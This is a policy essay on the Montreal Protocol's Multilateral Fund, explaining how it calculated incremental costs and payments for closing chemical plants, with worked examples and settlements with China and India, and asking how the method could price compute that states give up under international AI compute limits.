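# Paying countries to forgo AI compute: the Montreal Protocol's incremental-cost method and its limits

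## The ozone fund, AI compute limits and the case for payment

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund, financed by richer members, has paid the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. These are the difference between what a country spends by complying and what it would have spent otherwise, to the extent that a committee of donors and recipients accepts the claim. Researchers have since proposed international limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Such a limit would also require some countries to give up more than others. No international agreement limits AI computing power today, and the published proposals contain little on what a state should receive for accepting a limit. The ozone fund is a natural place to look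 for a method, because governments have used it for 35 years to agree on what compliance costs each country.

### What the treaty asked of poorer countries

The chemicals were mostly chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers put into refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine there and break down the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The discovery of a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, published in 1985, turned a hypothesis into a diplomatic emergency. The first version of the Protocol had industrial countries freeze and then halve their CFC output. In June 1990 the members met in London and tightened that to a complete phase-out by 2000, as UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records.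 (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which runs the treaty's secretariat.)

Article 5 let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year follow the schedule ten years late, and officials still call such states "Article 5 countries". The protocol also penalised countries that didn't join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993, so non-members would find it harder to buy or sell the chemicals.

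China and India still stayed outside, partly because they blamed developed countries for the problem. In the late 1980s those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). China and India objected to the effect on their growth too. Both governments had invested in the industry, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. India was also concerned that about two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find or convert. Its officials feared having to replace chemicals that Indian firms could make with substitutes that only Western firms could make. They wanted the treaty to compel those firms to share the technology, a demand that industrialised nations regarded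 as "environmental blackmail", according to The Hindu.

Neither country used much of the world's CFCs at the time, but they mattered because of how much they could use later. Together they had 35 per cent of the world's population, and Pfluger cites a projection in which rising consumption in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the delayed schedule. So the industrial countries needed to pay them to avoid future growth in CFC use, among other things. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's head, told the London meeting that newly industrialising nations needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase".

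### The London bargain

Nobody knew what this would cost. The consultants' studies that Tolba summarised for negotiators in Geneva in early 1990 started at $1.8 billion for all developing countries together, spread over ten to eighteen years. A study of India alone came to $1.2 billion up to 2010, in 1990 dollars and discounted at 8 per cent a year. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Second Meeting* (1990) also shows how much the India estimate depended on its assumptions. If India went on using CFCs to refill existing equipment, the cost to 2010 fell to $120 million, though India would still face about $140 million a year afterwards. Critics at the meeting pointed out that the study assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the substitutes would waste energy, and that it left out savings from recycling. The negotiators judged it too early to send governments any total, and carried on designing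 the fund without one.

The ozone fund was nearly not created. In May 1990, seven weeks before the London meeting, the United States argued that the World Bank should pay out of its existing resources and that donors should owe nothing extra. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) records this position without naming the delegation, but The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* dates the American announcement to 9 May and puts the sum at stake for the United States at $25 million to $75 million over three years. China and the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, replied that payment had to be in grants, on top of existing aid. After heavy lobbying, including from Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, the White House (1990) announced on 15 June that it would propose a fund after all.

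Two weeks later the London meeting created an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined. No member's share could exceed 25 per cent, which set the American contribution at $13.3 million a year. Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined. These sums are small next to India's $1.2 billion, but India's figure covered two decades and rested on contestable assumptions, while the donors were funding only a first three-year budget.

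The London meeting rewrote Article 10, the legal core of the bargain, to say that the members' financial mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries. Recipients could point to the word "all", but "agreed" protected donors, because the larger claims counted only once the fund's Executive Committee, with seven members from each side, had approved them. The meeting also revised Article 5 to acknowledge that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. If a country could not comply because it had not received them, it could notify the secretariat. The other members then had to consider its case before anyone could invoke the non-compliance procedure against it.

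India's delegate responded that the amended text met many of her country's concerns, and China's delegate said he would recommend ratification. Pfluger wrongly says both countries signed then. In August, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the upper house of parliament in a written answer that India was still not a signatory (Rajya Sabha, 1990). She added that if India did join, the government itself would pay nothing because the fund would meet the incremental costs of switching, though manufacturers and users might feel some effect. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

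Pfluger's larger conclusion holds despite the error. He argues that the payments were the main thing that persuaded China and India, backed by the threat of trade sanctions. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) also counts the trade restrictions as a significant incentive. It is hard to separate the effects of the payments and the restrictions because both countries faced them at the same time.

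### A fund that donors did not want copied

When the White House changed its position, it set the condition that the fund sit in a "nonprecedential framework". It argued that ozone deserved special treatment because the causes were scientifically established, the treaty's measures would probably work, and the cost was reasonable and predictable. In London the delegate of "a major potential contributor", again unnamed, repeated that the programme should set no precedent for other negotiations.

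The treaty has included a clause to that effect ever since. Under paragraph 10 of UNEP's *Article 10*, the text now in force, the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. The paragraph was a late addition. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), sent out in late May with proposed treaty language, contains no similar clause. The timing and the American statements suggest that the clause came from the United States, though the meeting's report does not identify who proposed it.

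In treaty language, "without prejudice" means that a text does not settle the matter named. A developing country therefore cannot cite the ozone fund as proof that donors owe it another one for climate change, and a donor cannot cite it as proof that such payments belong to ozone alone. The clause covers only environmental issues, so on its wording it does not apply to an agreement about AI and would not stop anyone from borrowing the method.

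The politics behind the ozone fund are more of an obstacle. Donors paid in 1990 on the understanding that they were accepting no general duty to pay, and they had reasons to think this case was unusually safe. One reason appears in the Protocol's preamble, where the members declared the amount of money needed "predictable". It would be hard to say the same of AI, where the value of what a country gives up may depend on systems that do not exist yet.

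### Compute, and a quota on it

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It appeals to people who design agreements because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors would do better to track chips through this narrow supply chain than to search for secret data centres. In the low-technology version of their scheme, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

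Chips differ in speed, so a count needs a common unit. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training, and its predecessor, the A100, performs about 312 trillion, so a thousand A100s count as roughly 315 H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude, since memory and the connections between chips also matter, but it lets analysts compare one state's stock with another's.

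A compute quota is the most compute that an agreement would allow a state to hold or use. A state's forgone compute is the difference between its quota and the amount it would have had without the agreement.

Suppose one state would have had 10 million H100-equivalents and accepts a quota of 8 million, while its rival would have had 6 million and accepts 2 million. The rival gives up twice as much, and its capacity falls from three-fifths of the other state's to a quarter. Money can compensate the rival more easily for the larger cut than for the loss of relative position.

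Negotiators could set unfair quotas without meaning to if they started from the compute each state already owns. The Protocol did something similar when it measured industrial countries' cuts against their 1986 levels. At the London meeting, a delegate from a developing country objected that poorer states had to go down to a level 70 per cent below that of the rich ones, and that would-be investors had been turned away because of the CFC quota. A state given a low quota under a compute agreement could make nearly the same objection.

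The smaller state could also hold out for a larger quota. But every extra chip the others allow it weakens the limit, and at some point they may prefer to pay for restraint. The smaller state can sell that restraint as long as the others worry enough about its future compute. China and India were in that position in 1990, when they had few factories but very large populations.

### What AI proposals offer

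Writers on AI agreements have noticed the problem, mostly in passing. The best-known proposal is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), whose title echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer in the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI development at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and share the benefits of the technology. The sharing is partly meant to compensate members for the burdens of regulation. This is similar to paying an incremental cost because it starts from the burden of complying, but O'Keefe does not work out how to measure that burden.

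Later work on benefit-sharing discusses in more detail what a leading state could offer. The state could pay cash, as a fixed sum or as a share of the profits of some AI-driven index. It could offer supervised access to its best models, or to models a generation or more behind them. It could also offer military protection or a say in decisions about how to develop the most advanced systems.

This work also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Aid, or access that the giver can switch off, leaves the balance of power between two states roughly unchanged. A state asked to abandon its own advanced AI programme might refuse such terms and want something that shifts the balance, such as rights of control over the leading state's models. It would have good reason to, because a leading state that pulled far enough ahead could stop paying without consequence.

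None of these proposals puts a price on forgone compute. Scher and Thiergart study how the United States and China could check on each other, and they leave benefit sharing out of their scope. The benefit-sharing proposals are based on what the leader could offer and what might persuade the other side. The ozone negotiators instead started with a list of the costs of complying and rules about which of them counted. The two approaches would not necessarily produce the same sum. Pfluger doubted that any later treaty could follow the ozone model without clearly defined and feasible payments, and nobody has yet defined them for compute.

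A payment on the fund's model would need a count of the H100-equivalents that a state gives up and a price for each. It would also run into a loss that the ozone fund largely avoided. A refrigerator filled with a substitute gas still keeps food cold. A state that goes without a chip goes without whatever the chip would have done, including military uses and uses that nobody has thought of yet. The sum to be worked out is therefore:

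*Payment = compute forgone × price per unit + whatever the price leaves out.*

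## How the Multilateral Fund calculates an incremental cost

The Multilateral Fund calculates the cost of compliance starting with individual factories. When a foam manufacturer has to give up a controlled chemical, it may need new equipment and training, and the replacement chemical may cost more. The fund subtracts anything that looks like an improvement to the business and pays the rest, up to a ceiling for each kilogram of chemical.

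Governments now combine such projects into national plans that run for several years and target the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Many firms first switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, but the Protocol's members later decided to phase those out too. Many then switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 the members agreed the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs. The fund may therefore calculate incremental costs for the same factory more than once.

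### The list of costs

The London meeting of 1990 adopted UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, and members approved a nearly identical version in 1992. The list groups costs by who bears them. For a chemical producer, the fund may pay to convert a plant or to build a new one that makes substitutes, though the new plant may only replace capacity lost at the old one. For a manufacturer that uses the chemical as an ingredient, the list covers new equipment, patents, retraining, research and higher operating costs. For owners of the finished equipment, it covers early replacement, recycling and advice on reducing leaks. The Executive Committee can also accept a cost that is not on the list if someone identifies and quantifies it.

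The UNEP text of 1992 begins with principles for judging a request. The fund should pay for "the most cost-effective and efficient option", so a factory that could use either of two substitutes cannot normally charge the fund for the more expensive one. No cost may be counted twice, so if the supplier of a new chemical includes a patent royalty in its price, the factory cannot claim both the royalty and the full higher price. The committee also takes savings into account, case by case. If a new process wastes less material than the old one, for example, the net cost of converting is lower than the cost of the equipment.

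When applying the rule about the cheapest option, the committee must also consider the recipient's industrial strategy and how the country can avoid losing industries and export income. A government could argue for a more expensive option on those grounds.

The fund covers recurring costs only "for a transition period to be defined". Under the last of the principles, the limit exists because the payments are an incentive to adopt ozone-safe technology early, and the committee decides how long to pay in each sector. If a substitute still costs more after that, the firm or its customers pay the difference.

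### From a factory's bills to a grant

The Multilateral Fund first checks the age of the factory. Without a cut-off date, a firm could build a plant that used a chemical already due for restriction and then collect a grant for converting it. For HFCs, the cut-off is 1 January 2020 in countries whose baseline years are 2020 to 2022, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). It is 1 January 2024 in countries whose baseline years are 2024 to 2026, including India. In both groups, the Fund pays nothing for equipment installed after the baseline period began.

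Developing countries had reason to dislike cut-off dates for funding factories. In 1994 UNEP circulated a paper arguing that existing factories in Article 5 countries could not keep up with growing demand. Without the Protocol, firms would have expanded those factories or built new ones that used the same chemicals. On that view, the fund should also help pay for new ozone-safe factories, since they replaced ones that firms would otherwise have built. The committee nevertheless restricted funding for factories built after 1995, and members did not tell it to revise the restriction until 2007, when they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs.

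A calculation based on existing factories leaves out most of the future growth that had made China and India matter in 1990. But officials can inspect an existing factory. If the fund had paid for factories that appeared only in a forecast, every applicant would have had a reason to forecast rapid growth.

Next the applicant must show how much of the chemical the eligible equipment uses in a year. This figure is the factory's baseline, which later determines the maximum grant. Most countries with factories also have a national limit, called the starting point, on how much of the chemical the fund will pay them to give up. The committee deducts each funded project's tonnage from this limit, so a country cannot claim twice for the same tonne. The fund also pays nothing for HFCs that a very hot country keeps using under a special exemption, because the country is not yet giving them up.

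The largest cost is often equipment, and the committee has to separate what the new chemical requires from what the owner merely wants. The environmental groups EIA and NRDC (2018) use the fund's term for such extras, "avoidable technology upgrades". If a plant needs a new foam dispenser because the substitute is flammable, the cost of handling the substitute safely is incremental, but the extra price of a model that also doubles output is not. The committee then adds the rise in yearly operating costs, mostly for more expensive materials, for as long as it has agreed to pay them.

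The fund exists to help developing countries, so it also deducts from the grant the share of a factory's costs that falls to owners in industrial countries. Exports raised a similar question, since the customers may be in industrial countries even when the owners are not. In 1995 a group that included Australia, Canada and the European Union proposed that the fund should not pay to convert or close chemical plants to the extent that they produced for export, according to UNEP.

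The last step is the cost-effectiveness threshold, a ceiling in dollars per kilogram of chemical that differs between industries. A simplified version of the whole calculation is:

*Eligible cost = (equipment − upgrades) + (yearly rise in operating costs × years paid) − savings*

*Ceiling = threshold per kilogram × kilograms used per year*

*Grant = (eligible cost or ceiling, whichever is lower) × (1 − foreign-owned share)*

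An imaginary foam plant uses 50 tonnes of HFCs a year. Converting it requires $400,000 of equipment, but $100,000 of that is an upgrade, which leaves $300,000. Operating costs rise by $50,000 a year with no offsetting savings, and the committee agrees to pay for one year, so the eligible cost is $350,000. This is below the ceiling of $450,000, which is set by the present threshold for polyurethane foam of $9 per kilogram. Because foreign owners hold 20 per cent of the firm, the grant is 80 per cent of the eligible cost. That is $280,000, or $5.60 for each kilogram the plant used in a year.

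The plant's first-year bill is $450,000. The grant covers $280,000, and the owners must pay the other $170,000, made up of $100,000 for the upgrade and $70,000 for the foreign owners' share. If operating costs stay $50,000 a year higher for another nine years, the firm pays a further $450,000, well above the grant.

Suppose instead that the same plant needed $800,000 of equipment, again including a $100,000 upgrade. The eligible cost would be $750,000, but because of the ceiling the fund would count only $450,000 of it and pay $360,000. The owners would have to find the other $490,000 in the first year. They might then look harder for a cheaper substitute, or ask why their government had agreed to the cut.

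India had 204 eligible foam firms that together used 3,312 tonnes of HCFC-141b, a chemical that makes foam expand. The fund allocated nearly $20 million to end this use, according to the Multilateral Fund's *A firsthand account* (2025), and India met its goal of a national ban by 2020. The allocation averages about $6 per kilogram over all 3,312 tonnes. But only 160 of the firms received support, so the average for the chemical they used was higher. The other 44 also had incremental costs but paid for their own conversions, despite the treaty's promise to meet "all agreed" costs.

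### What the word "agreed" does

In the example, the figures for the upgrade ($100,000) and the rise in operating costs ($50,000) depend on judgement. A supplier's invoice shows the price of a machine, but not what the owner would have paid for a plainer one or how soon the old machine would have worn out anyway.

Operating costs can be even harder to determine. In 2016 UNEP reported that the fund's secretariat had been unable to determine them for one group of foam recipes, which used a reduced amount of newer chemicals called hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). Small changes in the assumptions had too large an effect on the total, so the committee asked the secretariat for a paper on how to do the calculation. The imaginary plant could have the same problem. Its $50,000 spread over 50 tonnes is $1 per kilogram. If a consultant expects the new chemical to cost $2 more per kilogram instead of $1,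 the claim for operating costs doubles.

The committee settles some costs by fixing an allowance per kilogram for each industry, which saves it from having the same argument about every factory. Members still argue about the allowance, so the fund's incremental cost is partly an estimate and partly a price that donors and recipients have negotiated.

What counts as compliance rather than improvement has also changed by agreement. For years the fund would not pay for equipment that used less electricity than the old model, because saving power was not part of giving up the chemical. EIA and NRDC wanted the committee to consider paying for some energy-saving upgrades, up to 25 per cent above the normal threshold. In May 2024 the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 94/60* applied a framework for funding better energy efficiency to factories that make domestic refrigerators and display cabinets for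 shops, among other products. The fund can now pay extra for the same upgrades whose cost the committee would once have deducted.

The applicant's bargaining skill therefore matters. *Preparing for HCFC phase-out* (2009), a guide of about 200 pages from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, covers topics from refrigerants to the cost of converting foam plants. UNIDO wrote it after officials from more than 30 Article 5 countries showed at a workshop that they needed to better understand the technical and policy questions. The committee's terms of reference also give countries some protection in smaller cases. According to UNEP, if a country disagrees with a decision about a project with agreed costs below $500,000, such as the imaginary foam plant, the committee has to review the disagreement.

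Although the thresholds are negotiated, members can compare them with what finished projects cost, and they have started to insist on this. For the fund's next budget, they told their expert panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), to use past experience as well as the thresholds. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives both results for ending HCFC use in 2027 to 2029. The total is $549 million if the remaining factories are priced at the thresholds and $428 million if they are priced at historical averages, because past projects cost much less on average than the maximum the rules allow. Compute negotiators could also agree on rates, but they would have no finished projects to check them against.

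### The rates for HFCs, and the arguments about them

In 2016 members asked the committee to write guidelines for funding the HFC cuts within two years, as UNEP records. The committee took eight. It agreed most of them in December 2024, including these rates for larger factories:

| Industry | Threshold, $ per kg | Operating costs, $ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | 13.76 | 5.75 |
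| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Home air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

The threshold includes the operating costs. The committee decides case by case on industrial and transport refrigeration, and on any industry without a rate.

Small factories can receive more per kilogram because they have fewer kilograms over which to spread the price of a machine. A foam firm that uses 20 tonnes of HFCs or less can receive 40 per cent above the threshold, or $12.60 per kilogram. A refrigeration or air-conditioning firm that uses 15 tonnes or less can receive 32 per cent above the threshold. Firms that use less than 1.5 tonnes can receive up to two and a half times the threshold if they apply together and the average for the group stays within a lower limit. A firm that belongs even partly to a multinational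 does not count as small.

Because of the supplement, the ceiling is $252,000 for a foam plant that uses 20 tonnes but $189,000 for one that uses 21 tonnes. The second plant would probably not cost $63,000 less to convert. Any simple rule produces a few results like this, and the committee evidently preferred them to negotiating separately over each small firm.

Donors also conceded that the fund could pay to convert the same factory twice. Many firms had replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, sometimes with the fund's help, and now had to change again. Under the guidelines, they can claim for the second conversion on the same terms as a firm converting for the first time. This is generous but hard to avoid, because the firms had installed what the earlier rules allowed, and refusing them would have encouraged others to wait for the final rule before converting. A firm that used the fund's support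 to switch to an HFC with a lower warming effect, because nothing better was available, can receive funding for one more conversion if its country needs it to meet the final cut.

The guidelines left open how much HFC use each country could be paid to cut, which may matter more to a large country than the rate per kilogram. The Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025) announced agreement on a method for estimating the maximum, six months after the guidelines. Members had still not agreed how countries above the smallest group should deduct their HFC reductions in repair and maintenance, where technicians refill existing refrigerators and air conditioners.

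The method works least well for countries that have no factories to convert. Much of the cost there is for training technicians and customs officers, and a course costs about the same however little gas the country imports. The committee therefore set lump sums for meeting the first 10 per cent cut in countries that use up to 360 tonnes a year in repairs. The sums range from $135,000, for countries using less than 15 tonnes, to $360,000. They rise unevenly, jumping from $190,000 to $325,000 at 200 tonnes. Countries above 360 tonnes can receive up to $5.10 per kilogram.

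There is now a dispute over whether the smaller sums are enough. TEAP devoted part of its 2026 assessment to why countries that use very little may struggle to meet their targets. In July 2026 Cuba asked members to have the committee include those conclusions in its next review of the guidelines, due in 2028, and to consider "enhanced support levels" (UNEP, *Draft decision on review of hydrofluorocarbon phase-down cost guidelines*, 2026). The request does not specify an amount.

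TEAP took 15 per cent off its estimates for factories to allow for foreign ownership, and it has asked members whether to keep the deduction. It also found too few completed HFC projects to work out historical averages, so it relied largely on the thresholds. Nobody can yet tell whether $9 per kilogram is too much or too little for HFC foam, a question that earlier projects helped to answer for HCFCs.

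### The factory keeps its product

This calculation excludes the price of foam and the plant's sales and profits, because the fund expects the plant to go on making foam. The fund pays for the switch from one chemical to another, and leaves out the value of the business as long as a workable substitute exists.

Finding a substitute for HCFCs can take effort. Bestopuf, a small Indian foam manufacturer, tried cyclopentane, HFOs, methyl formate, methylal and water-based recipes, and had trouble with foam density and shrinkage. It settled on methyl formate after help from a government laboratory and a local supplier. Afterwards it received more enquiries from Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, where customers liked having a tested, HCFC-free product. The committee could hardly have deducted that benefit from the incremental cost in advance.

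If every recipe had failed, the formula would have been of little use to Bestopuf. The firm would have been unable to sell foam, but it would have had no new equipment or more expensive chemical to pay for. The fund has another way to pay chemical producers that close for good, but its ordinary method for manufacturers assumes that they will convert their production.

Some costs of a compute agreement would fit that method well. A state might have to pay for inspectors, staff training or cameras in its data centres. But suppose a quota stops a company from buying 10,000 more chips. The company has no new equipment to buy, keeps the purchase price and uses less electricity. The ozone rules require these savings to be deducted, so its incremental cost is below zero. The calculation leaves out what the company would have earned with the chips.

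## How the fund pays for closed chemical plants

The Multilateral Fund has a separate category of payment for chemical producers that shut a plant and build nothing in its place. These firms lose a business that might have run for another ten or twenty years. Between 1999 and 2013, the fund promised China and India up to $617 million for closures. These payments are the part of the fund's work closest to paying for forgone compute, because the owner gives up the activity itself.

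### What counts as a closure

UNEP's list of incremental costs includes those "arising from premature retirement or enforced idleness" of production capacity. These costs count only if the owner "previously used" the capacity to make a controlled substance and does not replace it with converted or new capacity for making alternatives. The Executive Committee can also set cut-off dates, as it does for factories that convert.

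The word "premature" limits the claim to the years of business lost because of the treaty. An owner who would have scrapped a worn-out plant next year anyway loses one year, while the owner of a new plant may lose twenty. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), report that this worried officials in Beijing when they debated joining the Protocol, because most of the Chinese firms that made ozone-depleting chemicals had only just started up.

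The condition about replacement prevents the fund from paying twice, since an owner who has already received money from it for a substitute plant still has a product to sell. The committee must also consider whether the owner could use the old site for another purpose, which would reduce the loss.

### Putting a value on a plant

The list has no formula for any of this. The standard way to value a business that has to close early is to estimate the profit it would have made, convert that into today's money and add the costs of closing:

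*Closure cost = present value of lost profit + payments to workers + dismantling − resale or reuse value*

The lost profit for each year is the expected output multiplied by the margin. The margin is the selling price minus the costs that stop when the plant stops, such as raw materials, energy and wages. The calculation leaves out the original cost of building the plant because the owner expected to recover it through the margin, and adding it would count the same loss twice. Workers' lost income needs a separate entry because the calculation counts wages only as a saving for the owner.

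An imaginary CFC plant makes 5,000 tonnes a year at a margin of $400 a tonne and could run for another fifteen years. If it stayed open, it would earn $2 million a year, or $30 million in all, which is worth $15.2 million today when discounted at 10 per cent a year. If the workers receive $1.5 million, dismantling costs $1 million, and the scrap and land sell for $0.7 million, closing the plant costs $17 million, or $3.40 for each kilogram of yearly output.

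The estimate of lost profit depends heavily on the assumptions. If an engineer thinks the plant would have lasted only ten more years, the estimate falls from $15.2 million to $12.3 million. Discounting at 5 per cent would instead raise the original estimate to $20.8 million. The closure schedule matters even more. If the owner may wind production down in equal steps over ten years, the lost profit is only $8.7 million, because the plant keeps earning in the meantime. The loss could be lower still if the remaining output sells for more as CFCs become scarce.

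A valuer also has to decide what would have happened without the closure. In China, demand for ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, and making them became increasingly profitable, according to the World Bank (2014), one of the agencies that carry out the fund's projects. Without the Protocol, a plant would have sold into that market until it wore out. But China and India had both joined by 1992, and their deadline for ending CFC production was 2010. If the valuer assumes they would have met that deadline anyway, a plant that closed in 2000 lost at most ten years of sales.

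The fund's method, which compares complying with not complying, supports the longer period, but donors had an interest in the shorter one. China kept some leverage by stating in 1996 that it would meet its obligations provided "sufficient funds are made available". A state negotiating over compute would do better to agree on the price before accepting the quota.

### Audits and auctions

Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese industrial ministries had an incentive to overstate their sectors' use of the chemicals, because higher figures could bring in more money. A producer seeking payment for closing a plant could also gain by overstating its output, its profit margin or the condition of its equipment.

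In March 1998 the committee therefore set aside $600,000 for technical audits of CFC plants in developing countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998). Only countries that had already submitted satisfactory production data were eligible. An auditor can inspect a plant and compare its claimed output with its records, but can only guess the price of CFCs eight years later.

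A small group of committee members drew up the guidelines for closure payments. In 1998 the donors in the group were Canada, Italy and the United States, and the other members were China, Costa Rica and India. China and India were thus negotiating the rules for payments to their own producers, with the donors who would fund those payments. That November the committee let the same group discuss actual proposals as well. Four months later, the committee approved an agreement with China.

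China relied less on estimates when it divided the money among its own producers. For halons, ozone-depleting chemicals used to fight fires, the committee approved $62 million in principle in 1997. China's environment agency held an auction each year. Each producer offered a price per kilogram, weighted by the damage the chemical does to ozone, for closing all or part of a production line. The agency accepted the cheapest offers until that year's money ran out.

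Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition pushed firms to bid close to their true costs. That is probably right where there were many bidders, but the agency paid each winner its asking price, so a firm that expected its rivals to ask for more could safely raise its own bid. An auction could also help a government decide which of its companies should switch off chips. It would be much less useful between governments, because the few states with large stocks of compute would hardly be competing.

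### Three settlements

The committee approved China's CFC agreement in March 1999 and India's in November, on either side of the 1 July deadline for developing countries to freeze production. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999), China would receive $150 million over ten years for closing all its CFC capacity. India would receive $82 million over ten years for closing its CFC capacity and "eventually" its HCFC capacity. Together the promised payments came to almost a quarter of the fund's income up to that point.

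The third agreement, in April 2013, covered China's HCFC production. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) put the maximum funding at $380 million, but UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* and the trade publication ACHR News gave $385 million. China then produced 92 per cent of developing countries' HCFCs, so these countries could not meet their targets as a group without China.

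| Settlement | Agreed | Payment | Yearly output, tonnes | End date | $ per kg of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs | 1999 | $150 million | 55,000 | 2010 | 2.73 |
| India, CFCs | 1999 | $82 million | 22,588 | 2010 | 3.63 |
| China, HCFCs | 2013 | up to $385 million | about 470,000 | 2030 | about 0.82 |

The prices in the last column are rough. China's 55,000 tonnes is its peak output, in 1998, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*. India's 22,588 tonnes is an upper limit for 1999, from edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. For HCFCs, the World Bank gives a target of cutting production by 47,000 tons by 2015. The Protocol required a 10 per cent cut by then, which suggests a total of about 470,000 tons. The true figure may be lower, since China also had to reverse any growth above its baseline.

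India received about a third more than China per kilogram of CFCs, possibly because its agreement also covered HCFC plants, though apparently without a firm date. India reports ending CFC production by January 2010, except for medical inhalers. But *The journey of phasing out ozone depleting substances* (Mongabay India, 2025) cites a 2023 report that still ranked India as the second-largest producer of HCFCs. If donors thought in 1999 that they were paying for an early end to both chemicals, they got it only for CFCs.

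Much of the apparent discount on HCFCs may come from the slower schedule. As with the imaginary plant, an owner who can keep selling for longer has less lost profit to replace. Chinese producers could sell a shrinking amount until 2030, when they had to stop, and they did not have to cut by more than about a third until 2025.

How generous a payment looks also depends on the unit. The Chinese government estimated that the 2013 agreement would prevent 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs by 2030, which makes $385 million about 9 cents per kilogram. Compute negotiators would face the same choice of unit. A payment of $1,000 per H100-equivalent would be generous for giving up the chip for a month, but much less so for ten years.

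Round totals like $150 million suggest that bargaining played a large part in setting the amounts, whatever the audits found. The audits still helped by giving both sides a common account of what the plants could produce, so they could concentrate on the price.

### How the fund released the money

The fund paid in yearly instalments. India's government and the committee agreed on a production ceiling for each year, and producers received compensation for staying within it. China's government issued CFC quotas to its plants and reduced the total every year. A firm could sell its quota to another producer or to the government, so the plants that would lose the least by stopping production could stop first.

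In 1999 the committee approved about $22 million for China and $13 million for India, including fees for the agencies that ran the projects. The fund could withhold the remaining money if production stayed too high. Zhao and Ortolano report that China's CFC production in 1999 was slightly below its target. In 1996, its overall production of ozone-depleting chemicals had been 94 per cent above a voluntary target. They credit the quotas and auctions for much of the improvement, though China had also begun to involve local environmental officials, who could check firms' reports.

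China closed its last CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. The World Bank counts six plants, while UN News counted five and put the remaining output at about 550 tonnes a year, or 1 per cent of the peak. The payments and audits seem to have worked for the plants they covered, although some Chinese firms later made CFC-11 illegally.

The 2013 agreement had similar terms. The fund would verify China's progress before awarding more money and deduct any interest China earned on earlier instalments. The first $95 million was to last four years, and Cooling Post reported that the fund would release it as China made verified yearly cuts in production.

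A quarter of the money came in that first stage, which required only about a tenth of the cut. Paying early leaves the fund with less leverage over a country later, when the cuts are deeper. But recipients had reason to want early payment. Chinese officials told Zhao in 1997 that they feared donors would lose interest in the Protocol and stop paying, and in December 1994 the fund had already been nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Each party to a compute agreement would similarly worry that the other would stop keeping its side.

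### Paying for plants that stood idle

The 2013 agreement also covered production capacity that China was not using. In September 2014 China announced that it had closed five HCFC production lines. According to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014), these lines accounted for 58,864 tons of production but 88,000 tons of capacity. A third of the closed capacity had therefore been idle.

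A donor might reasonably object to paying for the closure of an idle line. Under the lost-profit formula, the owner loses nothing unless the line would have started up again, and closing it does not reduce that year's HCFC production. A payment may even reward a firm for having built too much capacity. The treaty's clause is of limited help here because it covers capacity "previously used" to make the chemical, which could include a mothballed line but probably not one that had never run.

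If China had dismantled only its working lines, their owners or competitors could have started up the spare ones. The national ceiling already limited total production, so scrapping the idle lines mainly gave donors some insurance against cheating. It also made the closures harder for China to reverse later.

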